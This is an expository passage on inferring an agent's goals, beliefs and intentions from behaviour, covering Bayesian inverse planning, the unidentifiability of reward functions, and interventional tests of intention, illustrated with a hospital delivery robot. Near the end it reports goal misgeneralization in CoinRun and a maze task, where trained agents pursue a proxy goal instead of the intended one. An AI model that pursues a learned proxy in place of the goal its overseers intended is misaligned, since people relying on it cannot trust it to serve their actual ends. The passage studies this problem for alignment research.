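The products add up to 0.23. The posterior for the quiet-only robot is 0.13 / 0.23, or about 0.57, and the probability that the robot has a false belief rises from 0.1 to about 0.22. One trip has changed the observer's estimates of both the robot's goals and its beliefs, and these estimates are linked. If the observer later learned that the robot cares only about the charger, the probability of the false belief would fall back to 0.1, because that belief would no longer help explain the trip.

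A fuller model also represents where beliefs come from. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, multiply the prior by three probabilities: that the agent sees certain things from where it stands, that it changes its beliefs in a certain way after seeing them, and that it acts as it does given those beliefs and its desires. The observer can then infer beliefs from what the agent could see as well as from what it does. If a robot has just passed an open door with a patient talking inside, the observer has reason to think, even before the robot chooses a corridor, that it believes someone is awake.

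### Experiments with human observers

Psychologists developed these models to explain how people understand one another. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) set out an early version in which people infer goals by inverting a model of an agent that tends to act rationally. They could build on studies in which infants between six and twelve months old expected a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal. The infants could also infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two.

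The main test is in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Sixteen people watched 99 animations of a dot moving across a grid with a wall in the way and three places marked A, B and C. The researchers told them that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species heading for one of the places. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal.

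A and B were in the upper and lower right corners. When the wall was solid, the path round it was essentially the shortest route to both, and participants gave them similar probabilities until the agent took a step beyond the wall towards one corner, which made its goal clear. In other animations the wall had a gap, and an agent heading for B could have saved time by going through it. When the agent made the same movements round the wall anyway, participants rated B as less likely long before it turned towards either corner.

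Baker and colleagues compared the participants' ratings with four models. Three of them inverted a noisily rational planner. The fourth was a simple rule that looked only at the agent's latest step. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw each path to its end and judged what goal the agent had had in mind at an earlier point. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

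| Model | What it assumes | Judging partway | Looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | The agent has one goal throughout | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Subgoal | The agent may visit another place first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Changing goal | The agent may change its goal after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest step | The goal is probably what the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The 0.97 is less impressive beside the latest-step rule's 0.96, since all four models made similar predictions on most of the animations in the first experiment. The better evidence for inverse planning comes from the animations in which the agent had gone round a wall with a gap and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. The latest-step rule predicted about equal ratings for the two. Participants, evidently using the whole path, rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the changing-goal model predicted.

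The fixed-goal model fitted the first experiment best with β = 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model, because it could not represent a change of mind and had to treat detours as noise. An observer who finds that a robot seems to act with a low β should therefore ask whether the robot is careless or whether the list of hypotheses is incomplete.

The 2017 study added beliefs. In one scene, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. A method that considered only the trucks present could not reach this answer.

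Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with their full model, with two versions that each lacked one component, and with a rule based on the direction of the student's movement. These are the correlations across 73 scenes:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
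| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The version without a penalty for walking did badly on beliefs because it couldn't treat a detour as evidence that the student hoped to find something. The movement rule did as well on beliefs as the full model, but only after Baker and colleagues fitted ten weights to the participants' ratings, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters with little variation inside them. It did worse than the full model in a second experiment, in which participants watched someone search for a favourite food cart and inferred where three hidden carts stood. The full model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule, even with 48 fitted weights.

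Two details limit what the 2017 figures show. The researchers left out five of the 78 scenes they had created for the first experiment because the student's behaviour did not fit their assumption of rationality, so the correlations cover only scenes that suit the model. The high correlation for desires comes from differences between seven broad types of scene, such as going straight to the near truck or checking behind the building first. Within a type, the model's predictions for individual scenes were almost no help in predicting people's ratings of desire.

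Both studies measured success by agreement with human judgement. The researchers designed the paths and invented the student's truck preferences, so there were no real goals or beliefs to check the inferences against. The experiments are good evidence that people in simple settings infer goals by something like inverse planning. Testing whether such inferences are correct requires agents whose goals and beliefs are already known.

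### Recent systems

Doering and colleagues have such agents, because they simulate their pedestrians and know what each one wants and believes. Their 2026 system is a neural network that takes a walker's past paths and the start of the current one. It estimates the walker's preferences and which places the walker believes are closed directly, instead of going through hypotheses one by one, and predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path. The researchers trained the network on 2,040 simulated walks, each labelled with the walker's true preferences, beliefs and destination, but after training its only input is paths.

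The comparison was a conventional inverse planner with a movement model suited to the simulation, in which walkers take nearly the shortest path. With 24 possible destinations, a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. Halfway along the path, the network predicted the right destination in 36.3% of walks and the inverse planner in 34.8%. By the end of the path, the inverse planner reached 93.1% and the network only 55.6%. The walker's past behavior helps a lot early in a walk, and the network had learned to use it, but a correct planner helps much more later on.

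The network recovered beliefs poorly. It correctly labeled 76.1% of places as open or closed, but this is easy because most places in the simulation are open. On the places that walkers believed to be closed, its F1 score was 33.3%. This score combines the share of its "closed" labels that were right with the share of these places it found. When the researchers removed the part that estimates beliefs, accuracy on destinations changed by less than one percentage point. A system can therefore predict where an agent is going about as well without modeling the agent's beliefs, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that it has those beliefs right.

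Doering and colleagues assume the causal structure from the start and train their system on true mental states. They do not claim that behaviour alone would identify the beliefs and desires. Their system shows what is possible when someone supplies labelled examples of the robot's reasons, which an observer in a hospital does not have.

Another approach keeps Bayes' rule but uses a language model as the planner. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to estimate how probable each action would be for someone with a given goal and belief, then combine the estimates step by step. They used models with up to 405 billion parameters. To adapt a large model to the task, they trained a small one on 1,000 simulated household videos labelled with goals and beliefs, then shifted the large model's probabilities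 in the same direction that training had shifted the small model's.

They tested the system on MMToM-QA, a benchmark with 134 videos of a person searching for objects in a simulated apartment and 600 questions about the person's goals and beliefs. The system answered 81.3% correctly, compared with 93.0% for people. Nobody has to write down the value of looking in the fridge for someone who wants a snack, but the planner is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues represent the true probability of each action as the language model's estimate plus an error, and these errors enter the calculation at every step.

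### When the method works and what a longer list costs

Inverse planning works best when the observer has a short list of goals that includes the right one, knows how the agent plans, and sees the agent in situations where the goals lead to different actions. The maze experiments met all these conditions. For the hospital robot, an observer with two hypotheses and a correct β needed only three mornings with a low battery and awake patients to become 98% confident. An observer who doesn't know how the agent plans has no firm basis for the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule, and if the right goal is missing from the list, its posterior is always zero.

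Watching for longer helps only if the hypotheses predict different actions from then on. Ying and colleagues studied whether people take this into account. Participants played a treasure hunt in which one of several wizards held an amulet that the player might need, and a second character already knew which wizard had it. On each turn, a participant could pay a little to watch the second character take a step, or pay more to move. The researchers' model inferred the character's goal by inverse planning, estimated how useful seeing its next steps would be to the participant, and compared that with the cost of searching alone. Across 54 versions of the game, the correlation between the number of steps the model predicted people would watch and the number they watched was 0.83.

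People also watched longer when there were more possibilities to rule out. On one map, participants watched an average of 2.9 steps, until the character took a turn that pointed to a single wizard. With two more wizards on the same map, the average rose to 7.0 steps.

Longer lists also take more computation, because the observer has to run the planner separately for each hypothesis to find out what an agent with those ends and beliefs would do. If the robot may be sensitive to any combination of ten possible reasons, there are 1,024 combinations. With twenty reasons there are more than a million, even before the observer considers how much weight each reason has. Beliefs multiply the number again. Each walker in Doering and colleagues' simulation believes that each of 24 places is either open or closed, which in principle allows almost 17 million sets of beliefs.

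Baker and colleagues noted in 2017 that planning for an agent with incomplete information is intractable in general, although good approximations exist for some problems with millions of states. They also suggested that an observer could avoid considering every pair of beliefs and desires by estimating desires from a first guess about beliefs, then beliefs from the estimated desires. This takes less computation, but the two estimates could support each other even though both are wrong.

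In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) tried to do without a fixed list of possible intentions. Their robot arm watches a person do a task one to three times and must then do it with new objects in a new layout. For example, the person might intend to put the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, writes possible intentions as short computer programs. A planner scores each program by how rational the demonstration would be under that intention, and the vision-language model uses the scores to write better programs. The method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than that of systems in which a vision-language model planned without this kind of scoring.

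Zandonati and colleagues approximate the likelihood because computing it exactly would require solving many long planning problems for every candidate. There are so many possible programs that many fit the same demonstration, and the choice between those depends on the prior.

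## Why a fully known policy does not fix the agent's ends

An observer who uses inverse planning has to supply a planner, and the results depend on it. Even with the robot's whole policy for this hospital, an observer who knows the planner can only narrow the robot's ends to a set, and one who knows nothing about the planner can't rule out any ends.

### What stays open when the planner is known

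The quiet-only robot goes the long way whenever the patients are asleep. If an observer knows that it always picks the route worth more to it, the policy puts conditions on the weights q and c, because the long corridor is worth Q + C − 1. The robot goes long when the patients are asleep and the battery is full, so q is greater than 1. It goes short when they are awake and the battery is low, so c is at most 1. It goes long when they are asleep and the battery is low, so q + c is greater than 1. The true weights, q = 2 and c = 0, meet these conditions, but so do q = 2 and c = 0.9, or q = 5 and c = −3. The robot may therefore care a good deal about the charger, or want to keep away from it, and still take the same routes.

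Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved a general version in 2000, in an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

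Here R lists the reward for each state, and P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. P_π holds the transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy, so the inequality requires that no departure from the policy does better. These conditions are linear in R, and a whole region of reward functions usually satisfies them. A reward of zero everywhere always lies in that region, because every policy is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything.

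Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, also leaves an optimal agent's choices unchanged. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. The change makes no difference to the robot's reasons. If the robot is noisily rational, its slips reveal the scale of the rewards only to an observer who knows the rationality parameter β, because a robot with half the β and twice the rewards slips exactly as often.

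Another ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(t) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to t. If Φ is 3 in the long corridor and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 3γ on entering the corridor and loses 3 on leaving it one step later. Discounted back to the moment of entry, that loss is 3γ, so the changes cancel and the robot's choices stay the same. Shaping can spread a reward for reaching the ward over the steps that lead there. The policy therefore does not show whether the robot wants to be in the corridor for its own sake or only as a step towards the ward.

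*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly what various kinds of data leave undetermined about an agent's reward. One result is that an agent's choices determine the reward for an action only on average over its possible outcomes. Suppose another robot occupies the charger on half of all trips, and our robot cannot tell in advance which ones. A robot that gets 2 from the long corridor either way will choose the same routes as one that gets 4 when the charger is free and 0 when it is occupied, or one that gets −996 when it is free and 1,000 when it is occupied.

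An observer also learns little from behaviour about places the agent avoids. If the robot never takes the lift to the basement, the observer learns that the basement is not worth the ride, but not how much the robot dislikes it. A noisily rational robot would sometimes take the lift by mistake, so for such agents, Skalse and colleagues find, this ambiguity remains only for unreachable places.

### What more environments can settle

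An observer who can change the hospital can remove several of these ambiguities. Shortening the long corridor until the penalty for its extra distance is only 0.5 would separate c = 0.9 from c = 0, because only the robot with c = 0.9 would take it for the charger alone. If the charger were free on one trip in five, the robot that values only a free charger would average 0.8 from the long corridor and stop using it for charging, while the robot that gets 2 whether or not the charger is free would keep using it.

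Amin and Singh show that such experiments can recover every reward to any chosen precision, apart from scale and an added constant, if the reward depends only on the agent's state and the experimenter can rearrange the world at will. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter still can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and happened to choose this way.

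Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a 10 × 10 grid where the experimenter could only add walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried misjudged some square's value by more than 5 points on average.

New environments can remove shaping if the reward function depends only on the state and the action. In that case, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough, provided the observer knows the noisily rational planner. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar result for two agents that share a reward function and act in sufficiently different environments. If the reward can also depend on where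 the action leads, changing the layout does not remove shaping, because the added terms cancel along any path.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to copy the agent in the same environment. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that problems appeared when researchers transferred a recovered reward function to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on outcomes, the data may place essentially no constraint on the reward for any action whose effects have changed. The robot that gets a reward of 1,000 from an occupied charger would behave very strangely in a hospital where the charger was nearly always occupied.

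### A reward function for every policy

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a planner-reward pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R is the reward function. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns the reward function into that policy.

Any reward function fits any policy π under some planner, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Also, any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function. An observer who knows the policy completely therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and can rule out only planners that could never produce the policy.

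Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy: one with no ends, one that rewards following the policy, and one that rewards departing from it. They also show how to reverse a pair, by changing the sign of every reward and having the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest. Here are five pairs that fit the quiet-only robot. The battery makes no difference to any of them, and the numbers are the rewards for the long and short corridors:

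| Pair | Patients asleep (long, short) | Patients awake (long, short) | What the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-seeker | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | The higher reward |
| No ends | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Long if asleep, short if awake, whatever the rewards |
| Routine-follower | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | The higher reward |
| Routine-breaker | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The lower reward |
| Noise-seeker | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | The lower reward |

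All five robots take the long corridor when the patients are asleep and the short one when they are awake, but their reasons this afternoon differ. The quiet-seeker took the long corridor to let the patients sleep. The robot with no ends had no reason. The routine-follower took it because that is its routine when patients are asleep, and it values following the routine for its own sake. The routine-breaker meant to break its routine but failed. The noise-seeker wanted to wake the patients but chose the route least likely to do so.

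Observing the robot in more environments does not help here as it did when the planner was known. Suppose the observer moves the patients to rooms along the long corridor. A quiet-seeker would switch to the short corridor while they slept, but a robot attached to its old routine would not. If the robot switches, the observer can rule out that routine. But a longer routine that includes the switch fits everything seen so far, and so does a reward for following it. The observer also cannot rule out a noise-seeker whose planner always picks the worst route for waking people, because it would switch too.

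Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to measure how much this could matter. Regret is the gap between the best possible result for a reward function and the result a chosen policy achieves. Engineers might have to program a replacement that serves the old robot's ends without knowing what those ends are. For any reward function R, the reversed function −R is also a candidate. The replacement's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the results of the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that difference. Applying this argument to the reward function with the largest difference shows that every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible regret.

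Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this theorem in 2017 for agents whose reward signal is corrupted. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference thought that adapting it had taken little work. The theorem concerns the worst case. A replacement that keeps the patients' corridor quiet may well serve the old robot's ends perfectly, but the policy alone cannot guarantee that it does.

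### Why simplicity does not help

The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that Occam's razor does not solve the problem. Scientists usually apply this principle by choosing the simplest theory among those that fit the data equally well. It seems to rule out the hypothesis that a robot is trying to wake people by the worst possible means as absurdly complicated.

Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore needs only a few extra instructions to output the policy, and a few more to build a degenerate pair from it. The routine-follower, for example, needs the policy, a rule that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise, and an instruction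 to pick the higher number. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing a pair also adds little complexity, since it takes only two changes of sign.

How short these extra instructions are depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the quiet-seeker and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language "c-reasonable" if none of these conversions adds more than c to the length of a program. They prove that, in such a language, the three degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum complexity and reversing any pair changes its complexity by at most c. The proofs are valid, but the results follow mostly from the definition. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable is a matter of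 intuition. The same reviewer complained that the submitted version put no upper limit on its corresponding constant.

The paper's final step is explicitly a conjecture that the pair people would judge reasonable is more complex than the simplest pairs. The arguments for it concern humans. A reasonable account of a person has to include the exact size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and individuals sometimes change theirs when they hear an argument. In a talk about the paper, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to imply that every decision is perfect.

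This conjecture is much less convincing for a delivery robot. A pair can be complex without being more complex than its rivals. If the robot's designers wrote a route planner and a weight for noise, those two parts may be the shortest description of its policy in a large hospital. The degenerate pairs would then be a few instructions longer, because each must contain that description plus something else. If a Bayesian halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit of program, a quiet-seeker that is ten bits shorter than a given rival is 1,024 times as probable.

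The noise-seeker is harder to dismiss, because the difference in length between "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest", with the signs changed to match, depends on small details of the language. It would be odd if those details settled whether the robot wants to protect the patients' sleep or disturb it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the robot with no ends, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. It would not exclude a robot that has no ends on some days and follows its routine for its own sake on the others, because that robot's complexity is spread between the planner and the reward function.

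### Assuming competence, or learning the biases

Assuming that agents are reasonably good at getting what they want rules out the noise-seeker and any other robot whose planner reliably picks the worse route, but not the routine-follower, which gets exactly what it wants on every trip.

Much also depends on what "reasonably good" means. Suppose that on 95% of trips either the patients are asleep and the battery is low, or neither is true. A robot that wanted only the charger, but whose planner made mistakes on the other 5%, would match the quiet-only policy exactly and still take the better route 95% of the time. Assuming that the robot is nearly always right therefore does not rule out a false reason whose mistakes fall in the rare situations the observer needs to tell the two reasons apart.

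An observer can also make the opposite mistake and assume the agent is more competent than it is. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the outcome to random slips cannot distinguish this student from one who wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work.

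Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. They first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not exclude the reversed pair, because an agent that maximises R and an agent that minimises −R make the same choices in every task. So they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward function in some of the tasks.

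For tasks where the rewards are known, Shah and colleagues' method trains a neural network to act as the planner, turning those rewards into the agent's observed behaviour. It then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that make it reproduce the agent's behaviour in the other tasks. They tested their methods on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some gave in to small rewards nearby, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact calculation, and this worsened the results far more than learning the biases improved them.

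Some of the hospital robot's trips are a very small version of a task with a known reward. When the patients are awake and the battery is full, extra distance is the only consideration left in the observer's graph. If the observer knows that the robot counts distance against a route, the observer can tell that the short corridor is better on these trips. The robot takes it, so its planner does not always pick the worse route. If the robot plans the same way on every trip, the observer can rule out all the reversed planners. The test cannot rule out a planner that produces the same routes whatever the ends, and it can mislead if the graph lacks a reason that matters on those trips.

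A bias can even help an observer infer an agent's preferences, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its choice does not show which reward it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows its preference.

### Christiano's argument and normative assumptions

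The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that no amount of data would be enough to separate an agent's mistakes from its ends. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem and thinks it is still wide open.

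His central point is that predictive accuracy cannot guide the search. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces all the person's mistakes. Learning what the person was trying to do also requires a model of error, which marks some of the behaviour as mistaken and the rest as intended. Two error models can divide the same behaviour differently and predict it equally well. Suppose the robot takes the short corridor every Monday even when the patients are asleep. We could predict every trip by assuming either that it wants quiet every day but its planner fails on Mondays, or that it does not care about quiet on Mondays.

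Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. He writes that humans are not rational agents with some noise added, and that a science of the mind might conclude that the question of what they "really" want was badly defined. Much of his pessimism comes from the complexity of people and from his aim of building systems that make better decisions than the people they learn from. A delivery robot is closer to his narrow domains, but the observer still has to get the error model from somewhere other than the table of behaviour.

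To infer an agent's ends from its policy, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which concern which ends are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Observations of behaviour alone cannot supply them. In Bayesian terms, the observer needs a prior over planners as well as over reward functions, because no number of observed trips can change the odds between pairs of planner and reward function that predict the same actions. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share such assumptions. That agreement makes the assumptions usable, but it doesn't show that they are true of a machine. Shah and colleagues' method requires the observer to know a task's reward. Unless the observer has other evidence for that reward, it is also a normative assumption, because the robot did not necessarily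 pursue the end that an engineer ordered it to pursue.

The theorem concerns only what an observer can infer from the policy, so it also leaves open whether other evidence could identify the agent's ends. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet either because she wants the money and thinks she has the better hand, or because she wants her opponent to win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Examining her decision procedure could show which reason she had, provided the observer knows what its parts represent.

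### Which pairs a partial model removes

An observer rarely knows the planner completely, but a partial model can still do a lot. Consider two assumptions. The first is about the planner: in every situation, whatever the robot's ends, it is more likely to pick the better route than the worse one. The second is about the ends: they concern only noise, charging and distance, though the weights can be negative or zero. The table applies these assumptions to the five earlier pairs and to the robot that wants only the charger and plans badly in rare situations:

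| Pair | Competent planner | Ends limited to noise, charging and distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-seeker | stays | stays | stays |
| No ends | removed | stays | removed |
| Routine-follower | stays | removed | removed |
| Routine-breaker | removed | removed | removed |
| Noise-seeker | removed | stays | removed |
| Charger-seeker with rare errors | removed | stays | removed |

The planner assumption rules out the robot with no ends because its planner would produce the same routes even if the robot wanted the opposite. It also rules out the charger-seeker because the assumption applies to each situation separately, so a planner that is wrong in one situation cannot make up for it by being right in the others. Neither assumption restricts β or the exact form of the robot's slips.

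Together they leave only the quiet-seeker from this list, along with the range of weights that a known planner would also leave open. The observer can conclude that quiet is enough to send the robot the long way and that the charger is not, though the robot may still give the charger some weight. This conclusion depends on the robot's beliefs being correct, since a false belief can lead to the same actions as a different end. It also depends on the observer having listed every end that matters. If the robot's real reason is to protect the glass vials, the second assumption rules out the true explanation along with the degenerate ones.

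## Changing the situation to test a reason

An observer who can change the hospital can test the robot's reason without waiting for a morning when quiet and charging favour different corridors. If the robot takes the long corridor in order to charge, it should stop taking that corridor once it can charge just as easily somewhere else. If it keeps going the long way, it probably has another reason.

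### Moving the charger

Suppose the observer again considers just the quiet-only robot and the charger-only robot, each with probability 0.5. One afternoon, the patients are asleep and the battery is low, so either robot would normally go the long way. The observer moves the charger to the short corridor and sends the robot a new map.

The change makes no difference to the quiet-only robot, which still goes the long way with probability 0.8. For the charger-only robot, the short corridor is now worth 2 and the long one −1, so with β = 1.39 the softmax rule gives it a probability of only 0.015 of going the long way. But the observer thinks there is an 11% chance that the robot failed to load the new map, in which case a charger-only robot would still go the long way with probability 0.8. Altogether, the probability that a charger-only robot takes the long corridor is 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.015,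 or about 0.1.

If the robot goes the long way, the posterior for the quiet-only robot rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. If it takes the short corridor, the posterior for the charger-only robot rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82.

Repeating the test adds little, because a charger-only robot with the old map will make the same mistake every time. After a second long trip, the posterior for the quiet-only robot is only 0.90. Checking the map helps more, because if the observer finds the charger's new position in the robot's memory, a single long trip raises the posterior to 0.98.

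The observer could also install a second charger in the short corridor or cut the power to the existing one. With two chargers the robot can charge in either corridor, and with no power it cannot charge in either, so its choice of corridor no longer affects charging. A charger-only robot that knows about the change therefore goes the long way with probability 0.2, as it does when its battery is full. Moving the charger separates the two hypotheses better, because it gives the charger-only robot a reason to take the short corridor.

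Moving the charger can mislead, however, if the robot cares about both the charger and the patients. After the move, a robot for which either reason is enough values the long corridor at 1 and the short one at 2, so it usually takes the short corridor, just as a robot that cares only about the charger would. With a second charger, the values are 3 and 2, and the robot usually still takes the long corridor because of the patients.

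### What watching cannot settle

In a very small experiment by Déletang and colleagues, called "mimic", the task is to find out which of two agents leads, and watching them doesn't help. The agents, one blue and one red, are in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. The leader chooses its direction at random. The other agent tries to match the leader's step, but acts at random 10% of the time.

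The researchers used 1,000 simulated runs to estimate how often each combination of steps occurs. If blue leads, the probability of a combination is P(blue's step) × P(red's step | blue's step). If red leads, it is P(red's step) × P(blue's step | red's step). These two products are always equal, so an observer who starts at 0.5 for each hypothesis stays at 0.5 whatever the agents do.

The researchers then pushed the red agent to the left. If red leads, blue will usually follow, but if blue leads, it will still step left or right by chance, because pushing an imitator does not affect the leader. The probability that blue leads fell to 0.361 when blue also stepped left and rose to 0.823 when blue stepped right. One push is not conclusive, since a leader will go left half the time anyway, but repeated pushes give stronger evidence. If blue matched red on five pushes in a row, the probability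 that blue leads would be about 0.05.

Another of their environments has a reward behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key that opens the door. One agent picks up the key only when the door is closed. A second agent, trained only with closed doors, always picks up the key. Training gave it this habit because the key opened doors, but opening the door is not its reason for picking up the key now, since it does so even when the door is already open.

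### Intention as a change in behaviour

Ward and colleagues define intention using this kind of test. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice were going to lose her car anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend this death because, as he understands the situation, the pedestrian is not his uncle.

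The formal version uses a structural causal model with added variables for the agent's decision and its utility, which here does the job of the reward function. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. Leaving some details aside, it intends the outcome O if:

E(utility under π) ≤ E(utility under π̂, with O set to the value it has under π)

E is the expected value. For the charger-only robot on an afternoon with a low battery, the long corridor is worth 1 and the short one 0. If the robot were sure to charge in the short corridor too, that corridor would be worth 2, which is more than 1, so the robot intends to charge. Guaranteeing quiet in the short corridor would leave that corridor's value at 0, so the robot does not intend to let the patients sleep, even though it does let them sleep. A further condition requires the set of outcomes to be as small as possible,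 so that side effects don't count as intended.

The definition also applies to particular occasions. Suppose a recommender system's utility depends on how long a person watches. If the person falls asleep with the app running, the system gets its utility, but it does not intend the watching on that occasion, because no other recommendation would have made a difference. According to Ward and colleagues, an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gets this case wrong, because it counts the sleeping viewer as the intended result if that is the best result for the system.

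All this requires knowing the agent's utilities and its own causal model. The behavioural definition removes both requirements. The observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If Γ is the policy oracle and M is the model of the environment, the agent behaviourally intends O when:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with O fixed)

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises its expected utility under every intervention, and if it follows π instead of π̂ only when π is strictly better.

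Suppose the agent switches to π̂ when the observer fixes O. Fixing O at the value it already had under π does not change what π is worth, so an optimal agent switches only if π̂ is now at least as good as π, which is what it means to intend O. Conversely, suppose the agent intends O, so that π̂ is at least as good as π once O is fixed. If π̂ is better, an optimal agent switches. If the two are equally good, the agent switches by the second assumption.

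No real robot is robustly optimal. Ours slips and may have an outdated map. The theorem therefore describes an ideal agent, and an observer of a noisy one has to compare how often the agent takes each route before and after the change. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that the behavioural definition could attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, since it requires only that the system adapts.

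The formal intervention fixes one outcome and leaves everything else alone, but a physical change to the situation may have side effects. If drilling to install a second charger wakes the patients, the quiet-only robot will take the short corridor that afternoon. An observer who applied the definition without noticing that the patients were awake would wrongly conclude that the robot had wanted to charge.

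### The coin at the end of the level

Ward and colleagues tried their definition on an existing experiment with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent could miss it and run on to the end of the level. A similar agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

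Counting coins would have been a poor way to discover that the agent wasn't seeking them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it kept moving right, and most of the coins it got were in its way.

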